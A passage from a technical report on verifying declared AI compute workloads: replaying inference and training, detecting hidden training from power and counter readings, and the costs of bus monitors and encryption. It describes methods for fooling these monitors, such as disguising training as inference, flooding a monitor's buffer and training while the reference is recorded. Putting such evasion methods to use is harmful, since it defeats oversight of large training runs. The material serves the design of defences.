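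Training is harder to replay because each update builds on the one before. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that the differences between original and recomputed results grew as the Verifier recomputed more layers or training steps in one go. Hashing more often would keep these stretches short but slow training down. Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, instead round intermediate results so that small differences disappear before they accumulate.

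### Making replay exact

If the Prover's software always gave the same output for the same input, the Verifier could compare the two outputs byte by byte. *EigenAI* (2026) takes this approach for inference. It requires fixed versions of Nvidia's driver and software, and it bans tools that choose the fastest kernel by trial. It also bans atomic operations, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These restrictions can reduce speed and would inconvenience developers who often revise their kernels.

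More recently, Cankaya (2026) tested two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library, in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Their outputs were exactly repeatable without the settings that slow them down, as long as the programs avoided atomic operations and the Verifier knew enough about the conditions of the original run. The Prover would therefore have to record details such as kernel versions, how it divided the model among chips, and which requests it processed together.

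Cankaya also reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia GPU in software, so the Verifier might not need the same hardware as the Prover. Even a slow emulator could be useful, since it would only have to replay a sample. Another option Cankaya and colleagues mention is to let the gateway pick each token from a short list of the model's best candidates, so that the cluster no longer controls the choice.

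Exact replay could also expose some hidden work. GPUs usually process several requests as a batch, and a Prover could add undeclared requests to a declared batch. If the extra requests changed the order of the additions, they would change the rounding errors in the declared answers, and a replay of the declared requests alone would not match. Cankaya therefore treats rounding errors as a signature of the hardware and software that produced an answer.

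That signature may become less informative. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek published kernels in 2026 whose results do not depend on the rest of the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed. Such kernels make replay easier, but an undeclared request in the batch would not change the other answers.

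## Recognising undeclared work, including workloads the monitor has not seen

An undeclared training run leaves no record for the Verifier to replay, but it still draws power, fills memory and sends data between chips. The Verifier has to recognise the run from this activity, or at least notice that the activity does not match the declaration. Developers keep changing their models and software, so a monitor regularly encounters accurately declared workloads that it has not recorded before.

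The experiments described below used power readings, performance counters, response times or traffic totals. None recorded individual bus transactions. They show how much an observer can infer about a GPU's work from its activity, but a bus monitor might do better or worse.

### Three ways to judge a workload

A classifier learns from labelled examples. The Verifier records training, inference and other work, and calculates features of each recording, such as how regularly the power rises and falls. It then fits a program that uses these features to sort new recordings into the same classes. IMS, the neural network on the bus described earlier, is a classifier.

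A reference trace is a recording of one kernel or program, made under conditions the Verifier trusts. The monitor later compares the chip's activity with the trace and raises an alarm if the two differ too much.

A one-class model needs only recordings of permitted work. It scores how unusual each new recording is, and the monitor flags scores above a threshold.

Suppose an operator starts serving a model with a new architecture, new kernels and 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. Halving the size of each weight changes memory traffic and power use, but the work is still inference. A classifier will put the new recordings into one of its existing classes, possibly the wrong one, and usually won't indicate that the work is unfamiliar. A monitor that relies on reference traces has none for the new kernels, so it must either raise an alarm or ignore them. A one-class model will probably flag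 the work as unusual until the Verifier adds recordings of it.

### Classifiers tested against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses nine counters from Nvidia's management software. They read the counters once a second to record how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe. Only the two PCIe counters measure bus traffic, and they give just its volume.

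The recordings cover 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Training accounts for 867 runs, including 421 in which Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise it. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 covered idle chips or other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it classifies 30 seconds of readings at a time. It was right 98.2% of the time and mislabelled 3.06% of non-training work as training.

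When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy stayed above 99%, but the classifier had usually learned from the same workloads on other chips. To better test it on unfamiliar workloads, they left out one undisguised workload at a time, and an early version of the classifier averaged 97.6% on the missing ones. Accuracy depended heavily on variety in the training data, and classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

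A monitor cannot reliably identify training from the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic alone. Training has a typical range for this ratio, but Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately awkward configurations that did not train a model, varying the architecture, batch size and number format, and 101 fell within that range. The classifier therefore relies heavily on how activity changes over time.

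To test evasion, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between devising disguises and retraining the classifier for five rounds. The disguises included evening out the chip's activity, using less memory, imitating other programs and mixing training with inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed some of these completely, but after retraining it caught every disguise it had examples of. To simulate a disguise that the Verifier had not thought of, they then left each of the 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn. Detection of the omitted families averaged 92.2%, but fell to 42.6% for the hardest, which combined low-rank adaptation with a lot of ordinary inference. They had designed that family with full knowledge of the previous classifier.

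A rate of 42.6% could still be useful if it applied independently to every half-minute window, because a chip that the classifier flags 43% of the time would soon stand out from one that it flags 3% of the time. But if the classifier always catches some runs and always misses others, watching a missed run for longer will not help. The average rate does not show which of these is the case.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will eventually reveal training, because the backward pass makes training use about three times as much energy per token as inference. However, the counters do not record tokens, and a chip training on 1,000 tokens should use roughly as much energy as one doing inference on 3,000. The argument is much stronger if the Verifier has already confirmed the number of declared tokens by recomputing samples.

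The experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguises that spread training over several GPUs, even when it had no examples of that family of disguise. All the disguises worked at the level of PyTorch, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test an operator who writes custom kernels.

### Signals that are harder to forge

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the Prover cannot tamper with the counters, and today the Prover's own software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by measuring the chip from outside. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A random forest distinguished training, inference and other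 work with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data.

The optimiser's update was the clearest sign of training. Memory bandwidth limits this step, so the arithmetic units do less work and the power briefly drops. A monitor at the HBM interface should record the same moment as a burst of reads and writes, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure memory traffic. They sampled the current ten million times a second, but cutting the rate by a factor of 256 made little difference, because most of the useful signal lies below 20 kilohertz.

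Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises in another 680 recordings. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, a substantial delay for a Prover with a deadline. The detector caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, even though its training data excluded the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth, again low-rank adaptation mixed with inference, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that flags the drop in power raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule for this particular disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence that the detector would catch other new ones. They also cite 98.2% as the accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on unfamiliar disguises, when it is the classifier's accuracy over the whole collection.

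A later test suggests that a classifier can be unpredictable on unfamiliar honest work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data and applied them to new recordings. The version trained on disguises labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training, although reading prompts is a normal part of inference. The version trained without disguises made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip. Kimpson sampled the current more slowly and could not fully reproduce the original accuracy, so some of the errors may come from different equipment.

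An external probe requires access to the building and someone to guard the probe. Monfared and colleagues explored a way to measure activity remotely, without trusting the host or the GPU. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If other work is competing for the chip, the answer comes late. On an Nvidia T4, puzzles took longer when a small language model was running alongside them, and longer still with a larger one.

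In one of their puzzles, the Verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that requires many scattered reads of that data. If the Prover has moved the data elsewhere, the reads have to cross PCIe, which slows the answer. This could help check chips that the Prover declares idle, because a chip whose memory is full of the Verifier's random data has little room to train a large model.

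The puzzles measure only how busy a chip is, so they cannot distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues also acknowledge that another GPU of the same model could solve the puzzles in the chip's place. They describe the measurements as indicators of use and do not claim that the measurements would withstand a determined opponent.

### Comparing kernels with a reference trace

Reference traces are more specific than a classifier's broad classes. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used them to detect attacks on GPU programs. It relied on performance counters inside the GPU, such as counts of instructions, memory reads and memory writes. These counters are closer to bus traffic than power readings are, but they give totals rather than individual transactions.

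GPUs schedule work differently each time, so a trace of a whole program would rarely match one from another run. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore divide the program into kernels and check each one separately.

1. They add a short marker function before and after each kernel. It performs an unusual memory operation that shows up clearly in the counters, and it can also convey details such as the input size.
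2. They run the program under trusted conditions and store a trace for each kernel.
3. During later runs, the monitor finds the markers, selects the matching trace and calculates how closely the new readings follow it.
4. It tolerates up to three mismatches in a row and raises an alarm at the fourth.

On two Nvidia GPUs, a V100 and an RTX 4060, the method detected an average of 95% to 100% of runs under four types of attack. Average false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9%, but the rate reached 25% for a sorting program whose kernels finished so quickly that the counters produced fewer than 20 readings each. Running other programs at the same time also made honest traces match less well. Almusaddar and colleagues then used a model of a much older and smaller GPU to simulate a version built into the chip, which could take readings more often. This version slowed programs by 4.6% on average.

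The method is designed to protect an honest owner from an outside attacker, but in verification the owner is the Prover, who may be dishonest and controls the software that produces the markers. Nvidia's profiling tool also records only kernels in the same software context as the profiler, so an undeclared program running separately would not appear in the trace. The simulated version collects readings directly from the processing blocks instead of using the tool, but it still needs a trusted trace for every kernel.

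*Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes counters designed for AI. The counters would record figures for each layer of a network, such as the number of operations and the share of results that are zero. A small classifier then uses these figures to detect images that someone has altered to fool the network. It was about 97% accurate on three families of image-recognition networks.

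This is a different task from finding undeclared work, and Rahaman and colleagues collected the figures with software rather than from a chip. An operation count for each layer would still be very useful for checking a declaration. Their detector also adds about 4% to 26% to the original running time. They report this overhead as 3.9% to 20.7% because they divided the extra time by the new total.

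### A one-class model of declared work

Kimpson's main experiment tested a one-class model on the current in the power cable of one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. All the AI workloads used a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs, which also included ordinary training, non-AI work and five groups of attempts to hide training. In two groups, training shared the chip with declared inference, and the other three changed the timing or power use of training.

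The check had four steps.

1. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of each, none of which depended on the overall size of the current.
2. Using only windows of declared work, Kimpson fitted an isolation forest. This model splits the data at random over and over, and gives a high score to any window that a few splits are enough to separate from the rest.
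3. Kimpson set the threshold with separate recordings of text generation and idling, so that 5% of those windows scored above it.
4. During monitoring, a new window began every second, and an alarm started once three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training hidden in each of the five ways, although it had learned from no examples of training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over recordings from a separate test day, which contained 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

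Some details weaken the result. An alarm was already active when 47 of the 188 episodes began. Kimpson counts these as detected and calculates the detection delay only from the others. In every episode, the chip alternated between training and inference. The harder case, with both running at the same time as separate processes, appears only in three earlier recordings. The most inference-like of these never scored below 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629 that could plausibly have been 0.641 with different calibration data. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, or the mixture of low-rank adaptation and inference that defeated the classifiers most often.

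The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm occurred during the idle time. Text generation made up only about 28 minutes, and the test day had no declared prompt reading. The absence of alarms in 28 minutes of text generation is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour.

For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on the same GPU. The classifier also found all 188 episodes and raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation. Its results differ too little from the one-class model's to show that either method is more accurate. The one-class model has a practical advantage because the Verifier can fit it without examples of training workloads.

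An alarm from the monitor indicates that the work is unlike the declaration, but not that it is training. The monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, but the scores for that work were in the same range as those for training. It also flagged a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them all, so an alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson compares alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which start an investigation but do not establish a violation.

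### Incomplete and corrupted references

A one-class model is only as good as its recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. Some of these recordings are used to fit the model and others to set the threshold. Kimpson changed each set of recordings to find out how the check would fail.

If a declared workload is missing from both parts, the Verifier will notice the failure at once. With only text generation in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. A monitor that does this is useless, but an honest operator will want to help fix it.

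If something in the reference raises the threshold too far, the monitor can miss undeclared work without any sign that it is failing. Kimpson fitted the model to text generation alone, but set the threshold using both text generation and idling. Idling scored as very unusual under this model, so the threshold had to rise from 0.569 to 0.786 to avoid flagging it. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms during declared work. This happened even though all the recordings were honest, because idling was used to set the threshold but not to fit the model.

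A dishonest Prover could cause the same failure by training while the Verifier records the reference. Kimpson sets the threshold so that 5% of the calibration windows score above it. Once training makes up about 5% of those windows, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. In the experiment, 90 seconds of training in half an hour of calibration data were enough to hide the run that most resembled inference. Training can also get into the data used to fit the model, and the model then scores training as normal. When ordinary full training made up 7% of that data, the monitor no longer flagged any full training, though it still caught low-rank adaptation.

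In both cases, the faulty monitor behaves like a working one during declared work and raises no alarm. The Verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This test would have exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. The monitor corrupted by 90 seconds of training missed the disguised run but would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training. The Verifier therefore needs realistic examples of disguised training to test the monitor, even though fitting the model does not require them.

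It also has to control how the recordings are made, so that the Prover cannot train during them. Kimpson likens this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. Recording several sessions is better than recording one. In a rougher check, references made from a few minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of the same work on other days.

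### False alarms across a large cluster

At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. Assuming that alarms occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 300 to 63,000 an hour. That range applies mainly to idle chips. For text generation, the upper limit is 6.3 alarms per chip an hour, so a busy cluster of the same size could produce up to 630,000 an hour.

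Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would do worse if the Verifier treated every flagged window as an alarm. With 120 separate half-minute windows an hour and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, each chip would cause 3.7 false alarms an hour, or about 367,000 across the cluster. The classifier gives a probability, so the Verifier could raise the threshold for flagging a window, but it would then miss more training. The Verifier could also require several flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm, as Kimpson did.

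Inspectors could not investigate thousands of alarms an hour, but the Verifier might be able to check them automatically by replaying some of each chip's declared work, which would help to show whether that work accounts for the chip's time. Replaying one minute of work for each of the 11,400 alarms an hour would take about 190 similar chips running constantly. This estimate leaves out the time needed to move data and load models, and most large models need many chips for a replay.

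The Verifier is looking for large training runs, so it can also check for patterns across chips. At 11,400 false alarms an hour, about 32 would begin every ten seconds. If an undeclared run started on 1,000 chips at once, the number of new alarms would jump to about 1,000. A large run would also continue for weeks, whereas Kimpson's false alarm was brief.

This only works if false alarms on different chips are mostly independent. A software update could change the behaviour of every chip in the cluster at once, causing thousands of false alarms. The day-to-day differences in Kimpson's recordings suggest that smaller changes could have a similar effect. The Verifier would therefore want advance notice of updates and a monitor already trained on the new behaviour.

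### Keeping up with new workloads

The most direct way to handle new workloads is to register each one before the operator uses it. The Verifier records it, checks that the recording contains no training, and adds it to the reference. Kimpson used about 45 minutes of recordings for text generation. At that rate, 1,000 combinations of model, kernel and number format would take 750 chip-hours, which is trivial for a large cluster. Supervising the recordings would be much harder, especially if developers change their software every day. Kimpson did not test how well one model would work across so many permitted workloads. The more varied the permitted work is, the more likely some hidden training is to resemble part of it.

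Baker and colleagues would have the Verifier make these recordings on its own hardware, where the Prover cannot insert training. The recordings would then have to match the behaviour of the Prover's chips. Rahman and Tajdari's success on unfamiliar GPU models is encouraging, but they tested a classifier with broad classes, and a one-class model may be more sensitive to small differences between chips.

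Another option is to let operators use only kernels from an approved library. The Verifier could then record a reference trace for each kernel, and developers could build new models from the same kernels without further registration. This would suit ShadowScope's method, although the traces would also have to cover different input sizes. For a cluster that is only supposed to do inference, the library could leave out optimisers and operations that combine gradients.

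A Prover limited to an approved library of kernels could still run unapproved work, because training consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as inference. A determined Prover might also be able to assemble a weight update from ordinary additions and multiplications, though more slowly than with a proper optimiser. The Verifier would therefore still have to check the order of kernels and the writes to memory. Developers revise their kernels often, so a fixed library is more realistic for a stable commercial service than for a research cluster.

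Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips avoids the need to recognise each workload. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would require each copy of the model to exchange roughly 10¹¹ bytes a second with the others. They estimate that a group of 72 GPUs serving the model to users would need only about 1.4 million bytes a second. Most changes in architecture or kernels would not close a gap that large. For example, switching the gradients from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would only halve the training traffic.

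New training methods are a bigger threat to this approach. If DiLoCo cut DeepSeek-R1's training traffic a hundredfold, the reduction it achieved in the test described earlier, average traffic would still be several hundred times as high as for inference, but later methods may narrow the gap further. The limit also blocks honest large-scale training, so it suits only clusters that the operator has declared for inference. If a new service needs more bandwidth, Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let the operator justify the need and negotiate a higher limit. This would bring back some of the work of reviewing new workloads.

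The Verifier can keep its logs and check them again when it has a better detector. This makes evasion riskier, because a Prover has to fool future detectors as well as the current one. With access to the previous classifier, Rahman and Tajdari could hide training from it up to 94% of the time. After they retrained the classifier on those disguised runs, it detected all of them. A Verifier that had kept its logs could have run the retrained classifier on them and found the runs it had missed.

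Counter readings would take little storage. Nine four-byte readings a second from each of 100,000 chips come to about 114 terabytes a year. Kimpson's raw current recordings would take about 3.5 petabytes a day for the same cluster. Keeping only 25 features from each five-second window of the recordings would reduce this to about 63 terabytes a year, but a later detector could then use only those features. A compromise is to keep the features permanently, and to keep the raw recordings only for a few weeks or only from a random sample of chips.

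Retraining does not always make a detector better at recognising honest work. The classifier trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises was the one that mistook prompt reading for training, so the Verifier should test each new detector on a wide range of declared workloads before relying on it. Updates also have to reach the monitors securely, which normally means signed firmware. A search of old logs may come months after the run it uncovers, when the Prover already has the trained model. Its findings can support a penalty or a demand to hand over the model, but the search comes too late to stop the training.

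## Keeping the cost to speed, power and chip area acceptable

Monitoring hardware takes time, power and space from the accelerator, and an operator will resist it if it costs too much. Petrie and Aarne make a rough guess, without evidence, that developers could accept a 1–2% increase in costs in typical circumstances, 5% if they needed the hardware to satisfy regulations, and 20% if it had high-level support. For the $9.3 billion data centre in Cankaya's estimate, these limits would be about $90–190 million, $470 million and $1.9 billion.

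A monitor can use up this allowance in several ways:

- **Latency:** data or commands arrive later, and the chip may sit idle while it waits.
- **Bandwidth:** the monitor's own records and authentication codes take up room on the bus.
- **Chip area:** its circuits occupy silicon that could have held arithmetic units or cache.
- **Power:** its circuits use electricity and add to the heat that the cooling system has to remove.
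- **Storage:** someone has to keep the logs, possibly for years.
- **Engineers' time:** designers have to build the monitor, and operators have to adapt their software to it.

Slowdowns cost slightly more than they appear to. An operator whose chips run 10% slower needs 11% more of them to finish on time.

### Passive and inline monitors under load

A passive monitor never delays the accelerator, but it misses some traffic when overloaded. Suppose it can handle half of NVLink's 900 gigabytes a second and has a 50-megabyte buffer, as large as the H100's whole shared cache. When the link runs at full speed, the buffer fills in about a tenth of a millisecond. A Prover could fill it deliberately by sending a burst of junk data just before the traffic it wants to hide. The monitor should at least count the transactions it drops, so that the Verifier can treat the gap as missing data.

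An inline monitor slows the chip if it is overloaded, and it adds some delay even when it keeps up with the traffic. A pipelined monitor, which starts on new transactions before finishing earlier ones, can still sustain the full bandwidth if the chip requests its data earlier. At 3 terabytes a second, an extra 100 nanoseconds of delay means another 300 kilobytes in transit at any moment.

Delays to commands can add up quickly, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They measured Nvidia's confidential computing mode on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Like an inline monitor, the mode processes traffic as it passes, in this case by encrypting it. One test program imitated a language model generating text and launched 181 kernels at each step. Encryption added at least 12 microseconds to each launch, and the step went from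 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the step into one CUDA graph, which the host could start with a single command, the penalty fell to 4%.

The same arithmetic would apply to an inline monitor on the command path. If the delay did not overlap with other work, one microsecond per launch would lengthen the original step by 7%. To keep the slowdown within 1%, the monitor would have to check each launch in about 0.15 microseconds. If each step were submitted as one graph, the monitor could spend 25 microseconds checking it. It could also inspect the graph once and then only confirm that the host was submitting the same one.

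### Inspecting, sampling and counting transactions

The speed a monitor needs depends on the bus. These figures assume 64 bytes per transaction and a monitor running at 1 gigahertz, or a billion clock cycles a second.

| Bus | Bandwidth | Transactions a second | Transactions per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 47 billion | 47 |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 14 billion | 14 |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 2 billion | 2 |

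A circuit that checks one transaction per cycle is too slow even for PCIe, but designers can install many copies. The H100's HBM has 80 channels, each carrying about 0.6 transactions per cycle, so one checker per channel could keep up if it only compared addresses with the labelled ranges. More elaborate checks would need too many copies. The neural network in IMS manages 2.5 million checks a second, so covering the HBM of a single H100 would take nearly 19,000 of them.

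Recording every transaction is much harder than inspecting it. If each record used eight bytes for the address and direction, the log would grow by 375 gigabytes a second per chip, about three times what PCIe could carry.

Recording a random one in a million transactions would reduce this to 375 kilobytes a second and still catch large events. In the earlier example of a model with 7 billion weights, each training update writes 14 gigabytes in about 219 million transactions, so the sample would include about 219 of them. But it would almost certainly miss a single write that changed the address translation table.

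Alternatively, the monitor could count the reads and writes to each labelled region. With 64 regions and two four-byte counters per region, a full set of counts takes 512 bytes, and saving a set every millisecond produces 512 kilobytes a second. Even one forbidden write to the weights would show up in the counts. They would not record the order of events within each millisecond, so a sequence check would have to run on the traffic in real time.

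On HBM, a practical monitor would therefore check every address against simple rules, keep counts and record a small sample in full. On PCIe, it could inspect more of the contents and record every command, because commands are such a small part of the traffic.

### The cost of encrypting traffic

If an interlock also encrypts the data, it has to process every byte. Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost of AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and reveals any changes to them. With a 256-bit key, AES puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds half as much again, for a total of 75. They compare this with the H100's peak rate for 8-bit integers:

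share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

This gives the 3% for NVLink mentioned earlier, 11% for HBM and 0.5% for PCIe. (The printed formula for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.)

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the peak rate is misleading because it is the rate of the H100's matrix units, which cannot do the byte substitutions that AES requires. Encryption software would have to run on the chip's slower general-purpose units and would take up a larger share of their capacity.

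Dedicated circuits have much less overhead. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares several AES circuits. The fastest has 78,800 logic gates and uses 165 picojoules to encrypt 16 bytes each cycle. At 1 gigahertz, keeping up with HBM would take 188 of these circuits, or about 15 million gates. At four transistors a gate, that is less than 0.1% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The circuits would use about 31 watts, more than 4% of the chip's 700-watt limit. Longer keys and authentication would increase both the transistor count and power use, while a newer manufacturing process would probably reduce power use. Power therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than area.

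The delay can be very small because AES-GCM lets the circuit prepare a mask before the data arrive. The circuit then only has to combine the mask with the data, and it can send the authentication code afterwards.

If full encryption still slows the chip too much or takes too much power or area, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random sample of the traffic. The two devices share a secret seed that determines which blocks carry a genuine authentication code. The other blocks carry fake codes, so an attacker can't tell which ones are safe to alter. If the receiver checked one block in 100, an attacker who altered 300 blocks would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection. Unlike full encryption, this doesn't keep the data secret.

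Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs already encrypt NVLink traffic, so the slowdown can be measured. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in the result, found that encryption cut the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11–18%. They report a 10% loss for all-reduce, the operation that combines gradients, but they also report that its throughput fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, which is a 16% loss. Small writes between GPUs took about four times as long.

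In tests of whole workloads, well-configured inference lost 1–3% of its speed, badly configured inference lost 30–40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training loss to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. They did not measure traffic between servers, which a large training run would also have to encrypt.

They also report that the mode does not increase energy use, but this is true only for the well-configured systems. In one slow configuration, the GPU's power fell from 687 to 543 watts because it was often idle. Its output fell proportionally more, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, so it used 29% more energy per token.

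None of their measurements isolates the overhead of encrypting HBM, and it is unclear whether Blackwell encrypts it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Blackwell B100 introduced HBM encryption. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Blackwell controls access to HBM but leaves the contents unencrypted, because encryption would slow every memory access too much.

### Simulated checks on memory traffic

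The closest evidence on inline checks at the memory interface comes from designs that protect neural-network accelerators against tampering. These designs must process all the traffic between the chip and its memory to confirm that data have not changed since the chip wrote them, though they do not compare the chip's work with what was declared.

Many memory-protection schemes store a short authentication code for each block of data, along with a version number that stops an attacker from substituting an old copy. Some protect the version numbers with a tree of further codes. All this information usually sits in the same memory as the data. An eight-byte code for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic, and reading the version numbers adds more.

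*Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) and *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated several such designs and compared them with an unprotected chip. The SGX-style designs below imitate a protection scheme from Intel's processors.

| Design | Slowdown in Shrivastava and Sarangi | Slowdown in Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 32% | 22% |
| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | not tested | 8.5% |
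| GuardNN | 44% | not tested |
| TNPU | 22% | not tested |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | not tested | 10.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | not tested | 4.3% |
| SeDA | not tested | under 1% |

The lower-overhead designs mostly save time by fetching less extra information. MGX works out version numbers from the chip's own state instead of storing them in memory. TNPU keeps recently used authentication codes on the chip, whereas GuardNN fetches a code from memory for every block.

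Seculator and SeDA go further by combining the codes for a whole layer of the network. In Seculator, a circuit hashes each block together with its position and adds the hash to a running total using XOR, which gives the same result in any order. When the chip reads the data back, the totals have to match. Each total takes only 32 bytes, so it can stay on the chip. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that Seculator is 16% faster than TNPU, which would make it roughly 5–10% slower than an unprotected chip.

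A bus monitor could use similar totals to fingerprint everything written to a region of memory, even if the chip finished its tiles in a different order each time. The monitor would still have to hash every block, which takes a lot of computation at HBM speeds.

The results also depend on who ran the simulation. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reports an overhead below 1% for both training and inference, far less than in the table. One likely reason is that MGX's designers matched the block size to the accelerator's own transfers, while Xuan and colleagues fixed it at 64 or 512 bytes.

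The simulated chips were also much smaller than an H100. Shrivastava and Sarangi modelled a small accelerator with ordinary DDR4 memory, running five image-recognition networks. Xuan and colleagues modelled a phone chip and Google's first TPU (its in-house AI accelerator), running 13 networks. Their simulated TPU had 20 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about 1/150 of an H100's. Both papers covered only inference. On an H100, extra memory traffic would probably slow text generation more than training, because text generation spends more time waiting for memory.

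Most importantly, a monitor should keep its records out of the accelerator's memory. On-chip counters and a separate route for the log would avoid most of the extra traffic that causes these slowdowns.

### How fast the logs grow

At Petrie and Aarne's rate of 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, the kernel log of a 100,000-accelerator cluster would grow by a gigabyte a second, or 86 terabytes a day. A data centre could easily store that much, but a guarantee processor could not. With a million accelerators, the log would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. Petrie and Aarne would divide the analysis among the processors, or have each one keep a running summary such as the FLOP count described earlier.

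The true rate could be thousands of times higher than Petrie and Aarne's. The test program that Asad and Grunseid used launched 181 kernels every 2.6 milliseconds, or about 68,000 a second. At a kilobyte of logs per kernel, that is 68 megabytes a second per accelerator and 6.8 terabytes a second for 100,000 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne want each guarantee processor to hold months of its own logs. Ninety days of logs would take 78 gigabytes at their rate and about 530 terabytes at the test program's rate.

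Most of the larger log would be repetition, because the program launches the same kernels at every step. If the monitor stored the list of kernels once and then wrote a one-kilobyte record per step, the log would grow by about 380 kilobytes a second, and ninety days of records would fit on a 3-terabyte drive. A mixture-of-experts model would need longer records, because its operations change size from step to step.

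### Design and integration work

Petrie and Aarne think that building a working FlexHEG system would cost $10 million to $100 million. They expect designing an auditable guarantee processor to take 10–40 person-years, and checking whether existing network cards could do the job to take another 2–4. Tools that translate kernels into the language of the declaration would take about 4 person-years, as would basic automated checks. Including the secure enclosure and the 20 person-years already mentioned for describing and verifying workloads, their estimates total 42–82 person-years. More sophisticated checks would add at least 10 person-years.

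Even $100 million is about 1% of the cost of one $9.3 billion data centre, and many data centres could share the design. The estimate excludes the work of adapting each new accelerator and the time developers would spend declaring workloads and debugging around the monitor. Both would recur for as long as the rules applied.

### Comparing the costs with the tolerances

A mostly passive system might meet the strictest tolerance. Cankaya put the cost of sampling internal network traffic at 0.2–1.5% of a data centre's total cost. A guarantee processor as fast as Petrie and Aarne want might add about 0.5%, if cost rises in proportion to computing power. Together they come to 0.7–2%, excluding the cost of logs and engineering.

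An interlock that encrypted all traffic between GPUs would be harder to justify for training. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% slowdown, which is within the 20% limit but more than double what Petrie and Aarne think regulation would support. For well-configured inference, the slowdown of 1–3% is acceptable under regulation and possibly without it. For operators who already encrypt this traffic to protect their models, only the additional checks would add overhead.

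At the memory interface, SeDA's slowdown of under 1% would be acceptable if it held at HBM speeds, but the simulation did not cover those speeds. MGX with 64-byte blocks would exceed the 5% limit. Adding the cost of network taps at the upper end of Cankaya's range would push ShadowScope's 4.6% slowdown over the limit as well.

False alarms would add to all of these overheads. If they stopped a training run for one hour a week, that alone would waste 0.6% of the cluster's time.

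## Protecting the monitor from tampering

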